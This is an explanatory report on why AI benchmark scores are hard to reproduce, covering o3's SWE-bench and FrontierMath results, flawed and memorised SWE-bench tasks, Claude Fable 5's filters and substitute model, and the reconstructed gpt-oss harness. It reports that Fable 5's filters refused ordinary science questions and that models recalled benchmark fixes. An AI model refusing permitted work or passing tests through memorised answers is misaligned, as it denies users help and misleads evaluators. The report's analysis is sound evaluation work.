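OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 16 April 2025. The company left 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks out of its evaluation because they would not run on its infrastructure. The release announcement (OpenAI, 2025) does not list these tasks, but their number is enough to calculate how much the exclusion could affect the score.

The score usually quoted for o3 is 69.1%. If OpenAI got that figure on 477 tasks, o3 solved the equivalent of 0.691 × 477 ≈ 329.6 tasks. (This is not a whole number because OpenAI averaged four attempts at each task.) The score on the full set then depends on the missing 23:

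- If o3 would have failed them all, it is 329.6 / 500 = 65.9%.
- If o3 would have solved them all, it is 352.6 / 500 = 70.5%.

The most likely case is that o3 would have done as well on these tasks as on the others, which would leave its score at 69.1%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, tasks typically fail to run because their tests need network access or because two pieces of software are incompatible. Neither problem has much to do with how hard the task is for a model.

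The range matters more when two models are close and their developers left out different tasks, which Epoch AI describes as fairly common:

| Evaluation | Tasks used | Tasks left out | Share of the full score left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic's later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

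If one model is tested on 477 tasks and another on 489, a two-point lead for the first could therefore disappear on the full set. Anthropic fixed the tasks that would not run, which removes this doubt.

OpenAI also changed its scoring rule between generations of models. According to o3's system card, a report on the model's testing and risks, OpenAI gave models before o3-mini five attempts at each task and averaged only the attempts that changed the code. For o3, it averaged all the attempts. A model that passed two attempts, failed one and left the code unchanged in the other two would score 2/3, or 67%, under the old rule and 2/5, or 40%, under the new one. The system card compares o3 with the older models even though both the scoring rule and the harness had changed.

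The highest SWE-bench Verified result in the system card, 71%, came from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI trained not to refuse requests. Customers got a different version, so outsiders could not reproduce that result even with the full list of tasks.

For Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, OpenAI let o3 search the web, had another model look for attempts that had found the answer there, and counted those attempts as wrong. OpenAI warned that results with web search might not be perfectly reproducible through its API, the interface for customers' own programs, because the API and ChatGPT used different search engines.

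### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics test with problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that developers cannot train models on them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 and announced a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Other models scored below 2%. OpenAI's Mark Chen said on the livestream that the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it let o3 use a lot of computing power on each problem.

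The released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own evaluation. Epoch AI published this result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. Most of the attention had gone to the higher figure.

The two tests differed in at least four ways:

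| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview version of o3 | Released version of o3 |
| Problems | Probably the 180 in the November 2024 set | 290 in the February 2025 set |
| Computing per problem | "Aggressive" setting | At most about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page that also documents the main problem set, lists three possible causes: a more powerful harness, more computing, or different problems. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could not say which mattered most.

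OpenAI gave a fourth explanation. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and "real-world use cases", so its test results might differ from the December version's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and had tested the preview, also said that the released o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse than the preview on the foundation's tests. This is good evidence that the change of model mattered, because a different organisation found the drop using a different test.

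The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 were solved. If the newer set kept the older problems, solving only those 45 would give a score of 45 / 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had moved ten problems to a public set, and if all ten were among the 45, the score would be 35 / 290, or 12.1%, which is still slightly above 10%.

Nobody outside OpenAI could separate the other three causes. That would take runs that changed one thing at a time, starting with the preview model in Epoch AI's harness. Even if OpenAI had published its harness settings and computing budget, outsiders would still have lacked the preview model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test with a programming tool and 11% in Epoch AI's. Harness and computing probably contributed to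 that gap too, unless OpenAI had also changed o3-mini between the two tests.

The 25% figure may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers could get from o3 four months later.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only on the day of the o3 preview. A month later, Fortune (2025) wrote that the company had been caught up in "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

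According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation at the time, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

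Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 preview. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI said its contract had allowed it to tell them that much, and that it should have done so more systematically.

A developer with the solutions could train a model on them or use them to pick the settings that give the best score. Owning the solutions doesn't show that OpenAI did either. OpenAI doesn't have the solutions to some of the problems, and a model that had benefited from the solutions should do worse on those, so comparing its scores on the two sets is a partial check.

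Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model. By then FrontierMath had a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a harder Tier 4. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in the main set. In Tier 4, it withheld 20 of the 48 private problems entirely.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
|---|---|---|
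| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

The first row shows the difference we would expect if access helped, and the second shows the opposite, but neither difference is statistically significant. With so few withheld problems, the test could detect a large advantage but would probably miss an advantage of a few points. It also provides no direct evidence about o3, which OpenAI tested before the withheld set was ready.

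### FrontierMath scores in 2026

Epoch AI has changed its rules too, and it publishes a list of changes that lets readers see which scores are comparable. In November 2025 it raised the token limit for each problem tenfold, to one million, because models were increasingly reaching it. It then reran only some of the recent high-scoring models.

Failed connections to a model can also lower its score. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the main set, ten of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The published score was 38%, and it would have been about 41% if the model had solved all ten. The uncertainty was much larger for xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, where eight of the 48 problems had connection errors. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight that had errors, it would have scored 19%. That is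 unlikely, but readers can calculate this upper limit because Epoch AI published the number of errors.

Also, 42% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. An update on 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Mathematicians had written and vetted the originals, but outsiders had little chance to find the mistakes because the problems were private. Both of o3's scores came from earlier versions, so they are not comparable with results on the new one.

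By then models were far ahead of o3. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the main set and 38% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model had scored 98% on Tier 4. Tier 4 has fewer than 50 problems, so that score leaves about one unsolved.

Epoch AI has since built a test from unsolved problems listed on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, so developers cannot have the solutions in advance. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Epoch AI publishes some of the proofs along with complete records of the attempts. This design fixes the computing budget and rules out prior access to solutions, two of the matters in dispute over o3.

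### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out in 2025 were a small problem compared with what it found in the other 477 and elsewhere in the test. OpenAI sorts the serious flaws from its 2026 audit, which affected 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined, into three groups:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
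| Tests check for features that the task description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

One task in the second group comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The original programmer fixed three faults in one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the described fault fails.

There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. If they were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. A model that solved 400 tasks, none of them flawed, would score 80% on the full set but 95.7% (400 / 418) without the flawed tasks.

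OpenAI's other reason for dropping the test was that models had seen some of the tasks during training. The tasks come from public code, and the fixes are public too. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number. The published account gives examples but no count of the tasks each model remembered, so readers cannot tell how much remembering them raised the scores.

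Later scores fit this concern. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, shows that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026, when the company stopped running the test on new models. Claude Opus 5 therefore solved 485 of the 500 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. The model may have remembered or guessed what the hidden tests required. Some of the flawed tasks may also have been easier than OpenAI thought, since its auditors called them "extremely difficult or impossible", which allows that some could be solved.

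### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to decide whose answers to count. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which it did not release publicly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the difficulties independent testers had with Fable 5.

Filters screened every request for three topics: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. Flagged requests never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Through the API, the user got a refusal and could choose to send the request on to Opus 4.8.

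Anthropic described the filters as safety measures. Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are subjects in which a capable model could help someone cause serious harm, and OpenAI also treats them as risks in its system card for o3. But the filters also caught ordinary test questions on science.

#### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The filters let 80 through to Fable 5, which gets 72 right. Opus 4.8 gets 12 of the other 20 right.

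| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Leave out the refused questions | 72 / 80 | 90% |
| Count the substitute's answers | (72 + 12) / 100 | 84% |

Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. Counting refusals as wrong measures what a customer gets through the API without the substitute, while counting the substitute's answers measures what a user of Anthropic's apps gets. Leaving out the refused questions comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, but only on topics that pass the filters.

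That last rule also requires rescoring every other model. Suppose a rival answers all 100 questions and gets 86 right, including 74 of the 80 unfiltered ones. Its score on the full set is 86%, below Fable 5's 90%, but its score on the unfiltered questions is 92.5%, which puts it ahead.

#### What the evaluators did

The three evaluators combined these rules differently. Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, counted the substitute's answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated refusals as wrong. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, multi-step tasks, reported one score for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and another for all tasks.

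| Test | Requests refused or passed on | Fable 5 alone | Refusals count as wrong | Substitute's answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | About 8% | – | – | 64.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | 9% | – | – | 53% |
| Vals Index (Vals AI) | – | – | 74.92% | 75.14% |
| GPQA-Diamond (Vals AI) | – | – | 55.56% | 93.18% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.8% | – | 22.0% |

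Fable 5 came first on the Intelligence Index, and its 53% on Humanity's Last Exam was the highest score anyone had recorded, but Opus 4.8 contributed to both results. Fable 5's own correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam made up between 44% of the test, if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, and 53%, if Opus 4.8 got them all wrong. Artificial Analysis could narrow this range by publishing the two models' results separately.

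The choice of rule hardly affected the Vals Index, which combines tests of economically useful work. But the choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA-Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity.

If the two GPQA-Diamond scores come from the same runs, readers can use them to estimate Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. The 37.6-point difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at most 62.4%. It got 55.56% of the whole test right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 55.56 / 62.4, or 89%. Its fall to 94th place was therefore due mainly to the filters, and is weak evidence of how much science it knows.

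On Agents' Last Exam, the filters could flag a request in the middle of a task and cause a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so both models might work on the same answer. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on the same tasks. On tasks handed to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. If those made up 35% of all tasks, the overall rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, but the published figure is 22.0%, which would fit if only about 15% of tasks had been handed over. The 35% may count something else, such as tasks with a refusal in any attempt, but the article does not explain the difference.

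#### Tests that outsiders did not run

Anthropic also required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have held a copy of the foundation's private questions. Other evaluators also withheld their unpublished questions. In this case the evaluator held the in-house data, and protecting the test from the developer meant publishing no score.

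*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the filters made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This is too strong for topics that the filters let through, because evaluators could identify and score Fable 5's own answers, but it is nearly true for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic could run the model with its filters off, as OpenAI did with the helpful-only version of o3, but it would then be measuring a system that the public could not use.

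Anthropic could also adjust the filters at any time, which would change the scores even if the model stayed the same. To let others check a result, an evaluator would need to record the date and save the log of which model answered each question. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 by the time the article appeared, so outsiders could check only such records.

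## OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: reproducing a score without the tools that produced it

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's first FrontierMath test of o3 because they never had the preview model. OpenAI did release gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. But it did not release the harness behind their programming scores. Mavrin's *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes working out which tools gpt-oss-20b was trained to use, building a new harness around them and getting almost the same scores as OpenAI.

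### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified and gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%.

A model working on these tasks needs tools, which are programs it can call to run a command or edit a file. The model card says only that OpenAI provided a terminal tool "similar to the Codex CLI", the company's command-line programming assistant. It does not give the tool's definition or the harness's rules for handling errors. OpenAI did publish basic versions of the models' web browsing and Python tools, so Mavrin's statement that it disclosed neither the tools nor the harness is slightly too strong.

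Tools also raised gpt-oss-20b's score in mathematics, from 72.1% to 90.4% on the 2025 AIME at medium effort. According to Mavrin, OpenAI's published evaluation code runs the AIME only without tools, so outsiders had ready-made code for checking the lower score but not the higher one.

### 860 calls to a tool that did not exist

The first clue came from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, where gpt-oss-120b had scored only 26%. To compare models on equal terms, the leaderboard's maintainers run them all in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command line, and they do not tune it to raise scores.

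In the posted logs, gpt-oss-120b called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had not defined one. Codex has a tool of that name for editing files, and Mavrin concluded that OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to use it. The model called it for every edit, whether or not it was available. When Mavrin added the Codex version to the harness, the problem disappeared.

### Recovering the other tools

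If training had left one such habit, the model's behaviour might reveal other tools as well. Mavrin looked for them in six steps:

1. Extract 5,683 records from the logs, each linking the model's intention and reasoning to the tool it called.
2. Give the model 651 passages of reasoning with no tool definitions, and record what it tries to call. The most common calls were to `container.exec` (4.8%), which runs commands, and `repo_browser.print_tree` (3.4%), which lists the files in a folder.
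3. Use more specific prompts to find out what information the model sends to each tool, such as a file path or a search term.
4. Define the recovered tools and check that the model now calls them more often.
5. Ask the model 160 times to list the tools in the `repo_browser` group, and compare its lists with its actual calls.
6. Ask the model to call each tool by name and to describe its inputs, then discard any input that appears only in the descriptions.

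The comparison in step 5 was necessary because a model asked about its tools will also make some up. This one named more than 170 in the `repo_browser` group alone. Mavrin accepted a tool as real only if the model had also tried to call it in the earlier steps:

| Tool | Share of answers naming it | Actual calls | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
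| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `list_files` | 10.6% | 2 | Probably another name for `print_tree` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Invented |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |

The model's own descriptions of its tools would have been a poor guide, since they included two invented tools more often than `apply_patch`. The evidence from its calls is also thin in places, as Mavrin classified `open_file` as a real tool based on three calls and `list_files` as an alternative name based on two. But the model stopped using the alternative names once Mavrin had defined the three main tools for listing, searching and reading, which supports the classifications.

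Defining the tools made the model use them much more often. On prompts that asked it to explore a project, it called `print_tree` 98.6% of the time, up from 29.4%. On search prompts, it called `search` 58.8% of the time, up from 3.8%. OpenAI's documentation puts tool definitions in the developer message, which holds an application's instructions. However, the model did not call the tools reliably until Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message, which comes first and sets the model's identity and reasoning effort.

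### The model's own message format

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a message format called harmony. Special markers show where each message starts and ends, and every message from the model belongs to one of three channels, for reasoning, tool calls or the final answer. Most software for running models uses a different format, Chat Completions, and has to convert between the two. Mavrin suspected that this conversion distorted the model's output. In the model card, OpenAI also warns that using harmony properly is "critical" to getting the best results.

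Mavrin therefore adapted mini-SWE-agent to read and write harmony directly. The new harness also lets the model retry a malformed tool call up to ten times. Mavrin published the code, so others can rerun the test.

### How close the scores came

| Test of gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
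| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

All three published scores are well inside Mavrin's intervals, but the intervals are wide. A published score of 57% or 64% at high effort would also have counted as a match, so agreement to within 0.3 points is partly luck.

The two SWE-bench tests also differed slightly, since OpenAI used the same 477 tasks as for o3 and Mavrin used the full set of 500. At high effort, the model's reasoning often exceeded the limit of about 131,000 tokens, and Mavrin reran those attempts until the model finished. If OpenAI counted such attempts as failures, Mavrin's rule was more generous. For example, if 20 tasks had exceeded the limit and the model had solved half of them on a later attempt, the reruns would have added two percentage points. Mavrin describes no reruns at medium effort, so the match there is better evidence.

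A single run on 500 tasks cannot produce the medium score of 53.3%, because each task is worth 0.2 points. Mavrin may have averaged several runs or lost a task, but the paper does not explain the figure.

### What a matching score can show

Mavrin's result shows that the model OpenAI released can reach the scores OpenAI published, so we need not assume that the company tested a stronger version than it released, as it did with o3.

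A team at Amazon's AWS AI Labs got nearly the same score as Mavrin for gpt-oss-20b, 59.84% give or take 1.92 points, with a different harness. That harness, described in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), has its own tools and communicates with the model through Chat Completions. Mavrin's score therefore does not show which of the two harnesses OpenAI's resembled, or that OpenAI used the tools Mavrin recovered. The AWS result also contradicts Mavrin's claim that the model needs harmony's native format to use tools properly, although the AWS team first had to repair the conversion.

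Mavrin's test is therefore not quite direct reproducibility, because the harness is a reconstruction. The test also leaves open whether the score measures programming ability. If some of the fixes were in gpt-oss-20b's training data, the model could have repeated them in both OpenAI's evaluation and Mavrin's. Mavrin acknowledges this problem but does not examine it.

The method would be harder to use on a closed model. Mavrin could control the exact text the model received, read all of its reasoning and query the same version thousands of times. With a closed model, the developer's server puts customers' messages into the model's format and may hide the reasoning. The developer can also change or withdraw the model. Outsiders can still try different harnesses and compare the scores, as the AWS team did with many closed models.

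### Why gpt-oss-120b scored 26%

Mavrin also blamed the harness for the 36-point gap between OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-120b and the leaderboard's, but did not test the larger model. Other evaluators did:

| Evaluator | Harness | gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench leaderboard | mini-SWE-agent | 26% |
| Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent | 33.6% |
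| AWS team, first attempt | Simple Strands Agent | 42% |
| AWS team, after a repair | Simple Strands Agent | 64.6% |

Like the leaderboard, Vals AI gives models only a command line, and its score is almost as low. Reasoning effort alone cannot explain these two results, because OpenAI reports 47.9% for gpt-oss-120b even at low effort. Temperature may have contributed, because earlier releases of the leaderboard's harness set it to 0, while OpenAI recommends 1 for these models.

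Gupta and colleagues traced their own low score to the conversion between formats. At a temperature of 1, the model occasionally misplaced one of harmony's markers. The server software then attached the marker to the tool's name, and the harness rejected the call because no tool had that name. In one task, the model tried to read part of a file and got an error about an invalid name. Because the stray marker was not visible to the model, it responded as if it had used the tool incorrectly. After another failed attempt, it ran a search instead.

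With the repair, the server reports garbled output as an error, and the harness asks the model for a new answer. This raised the score by more than 22 points with the same model and tasks, which strongly supports Mavrin's view that most of the gap came from the software around the model.

### How much the harness matters for other models

gpt-oss is an extreme case, but the harness has a large effect on other models too. The 15% difference that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified was for Kimi K2 Thinking, and GPT-5's scores differed by up to 11%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested models on 50 of the tasks with two harnesses, one built for programming and one for general use. GPT-5 solved 46% with the first and 12% with the second.

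Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs for each combination:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
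| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness could not recover from errors. The improved one retried failed tool calls and shortened the record of earlier steps, and the full one also checked the model's work. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. A different model scored highest with each harness.

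The comparison favours their argument, because they chose models with very similar scores and very different harnesses. A weaker model or three good harnesses could have reversed the result. With only 100 tasks and two runs, some of the changes in ranking could also be due to chance. The experiment still shows that a lead of two or three points means little if the models ran in different harnesses.

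Running every model in the same harness solves this problem, but the harness can suit one model much worse than the rest, as the 26% for gpt-oss-120b shows. Adapting the harness to each model avoids that, but Epoch AI warns that evaluators may end up tuning it to the test.

Developers' own harnesses may not be much better than good public ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Sonnet 4 of 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 72.4% in a public harness with more tools and 72.7% in Anthropic's own harness. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores in the last two harnesses were half a point apart. An outsider may therefore be able to reproduce a developer's score without knowing the developer's harness, if the substitute is good enough.

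### The company that hosts the model

Open-weight models are large, so many evaluators pay a hosting company to run them. When Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA-Diamond, every model's score depended on the host, partly because some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short. The problems were worse for a newer model, GLM-4.6, than for established ones.

A fault that affected gpt-oss in particular dropped the reasoning effort setting from requests sent to Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many hosts. Low, medium and high effort all gave the same result. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1% on GPQA-Diamond at low effort and 80.1% at high effort. An evaluator who asked for high effort and unknowingly got low could publish a score 13 points too low.

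Such problems appeared soon after the release. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b and found surprising differences between hosts. The blogger Durner cites early results in which the model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond through Amazon Bedrock than through the best host, but adds that later reports gave higher accuracies.

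The interface can affect a model's score as much as the host does. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that one of its models scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through the company's own interface than through Chat Completions.

### How often outsiders confirm developers' scores

Despite all this, outsiders who test developers' claims usually confirm them. Epoch AI's check of published GPQA-Diamond scores covered one model from each of eight developers, and none of the scores differed significantly from its own:

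| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven developers that had published scores reported higher ones than Epoch AI measured, by 1.4 points on average. The test could not detect differences smaller than about four to six points, so it rules out large exaggeration but not a small advantage, which a developer might get by publishing its best run. The harness also has little influence on GPQA-Diamond scores.

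The AWS study is more informative because it covers tests in which the harness matters a lot. Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times and compared the results with 66 published scores from four programming and command-line tests. The published score was inside their 95% interval in 44 cases, below it in 17 and above it in five. In those five cases, the team's scores were lower than the published ones by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The largest difference in the other direction was 16 points, for Gemini 3 Flash on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2, where Google had published 47.6% and the AWS team got 63.6%.

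Six of the 66 scores came from a test's public leaderboard rather than from the model's developer. The AWS team also adapted its harness to each family of models. For example, it gave OpenAI's models `apply_patch` and told some Claude models to aim for a certain number of tool calls. The study therefore shows that a skilled team that knows how each model tends to behave can match published scores. A team using a standard harness would have confirmed far fewer.

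Two scores can also agree because both evaluations share a flaw. The public version of SWE-bench Pro left later changes to each project in its history, so a model could look up the correct fix. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on this version, above Anthropic's published 53.4%, but 50.6% after the AWS team removed the later history. Qwen3-Coder Next fell from 57.8% to 43.4%, close to its published 44.3%. Whether Anthropic's score is valid depends on which version the company used.

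Evaluators' results are not fully independent of the published scores either. Epoch AI says that evaluators who use outside hosts have to experiment a lot to replicate known scores before they can trust their setup. Evaluators will look for a fault if their score is 20 points below the published one, but they have less reason to look if it matches. This makes agreement more likely, but a match is still good evidence that the published score was attainable, because repairing a harness cannot make a model solve problems that are beyond it.

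The evidence so far suggests that developers' scores on public tests are mostly sound but hard to check. To confirm the gpt-oss scores, Mavrin needed thousands of queries and the AWS team had to repair its server software. Few developers make checking easier. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Only eight retested the models they compared in a common setup, while 22 copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. Even if every copied score was accurate, a difference between two models in those reports could come from the harnesses used to test them.

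## Usage statistics from private conversations with ChatGPT and Claude

Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's finding that 73% of messages to ChatGPT are unrelated to work, because it comes from private conversations. Like the count of Brazil's most-cited papers, the finding depends on records that one organisation holds, but in this case nobody can buy even the raw data. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified result for gpt-oss-20b is easier to check, since anyone with enough computing power can run the model on the benchmark and compare results.

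### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied messages from May 2024 to mid-2025. By the end of that period, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. They produced their main results in five steps:

1. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from the consumer plans and picked one message from each.
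2. They left out users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or were not logged in. They also left out deleted conversations and closed or banned accounts.
3. An internal tool called Privacy Filter removed personal information.
4. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, read each message along with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to a category. Separate prompts covered whether the message was for work, which of 24 topics it belonged to, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was just expressing something.
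5. They added up the labels, weighted them to match ChatGPT's total traffic, and hid any work activity with fewer than 100 users.

No researcher read any messages. For a separate analysis of the occupations of about 130,000 users, a vendor held the employment data in a "data clean room". As in the remote laboratories for citation data, the researchers could submit queries but receive only totals. Each total had to cover at least 100 users.

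The study found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Because the sample is so large, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.03 percentage points. The exclusions and the labels could change this figure much more.

The study's estimate of 716 million work messages a day in June 2025 applies the sample's 27% work share to all 2,627 million daily messages on consumer plans, including those from users excluded from the sample. The study's description of its data does not give the excluded users' share of traffic, so the percentages for them in this example are invented. If they sent 20% of the messages and half of theirs were for work, the overall work share would be 0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 50 = 31.6%, or about 830 million messages a day.

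The unit of classification also matters. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, explained on the blog forklightning that the team classified single messages in context because some people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics, and a single message often makes no sense alone. Deming called this kind of classification "an art rather than a science".

The team checked its prompts against human judgement using WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, this check covered only 149 conversations, and the human judges often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied. A model cannot closely match human judges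 who disagree with each other, so the study's results on satisfaction deserve much less trust than its results on topics.

The blogger also ran the published work prompt on an invented conversation about work that ended with a casual remark. The model labelled the last message as not work. This single example shows how the method could undercount work, but not how often this happens.

### Anthropic's Clio and the Economic Index

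Anthropic uses a system called Clio to analyse conversations, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by naming the task the user wanted done. The system then groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Finally, the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to specific tasks.

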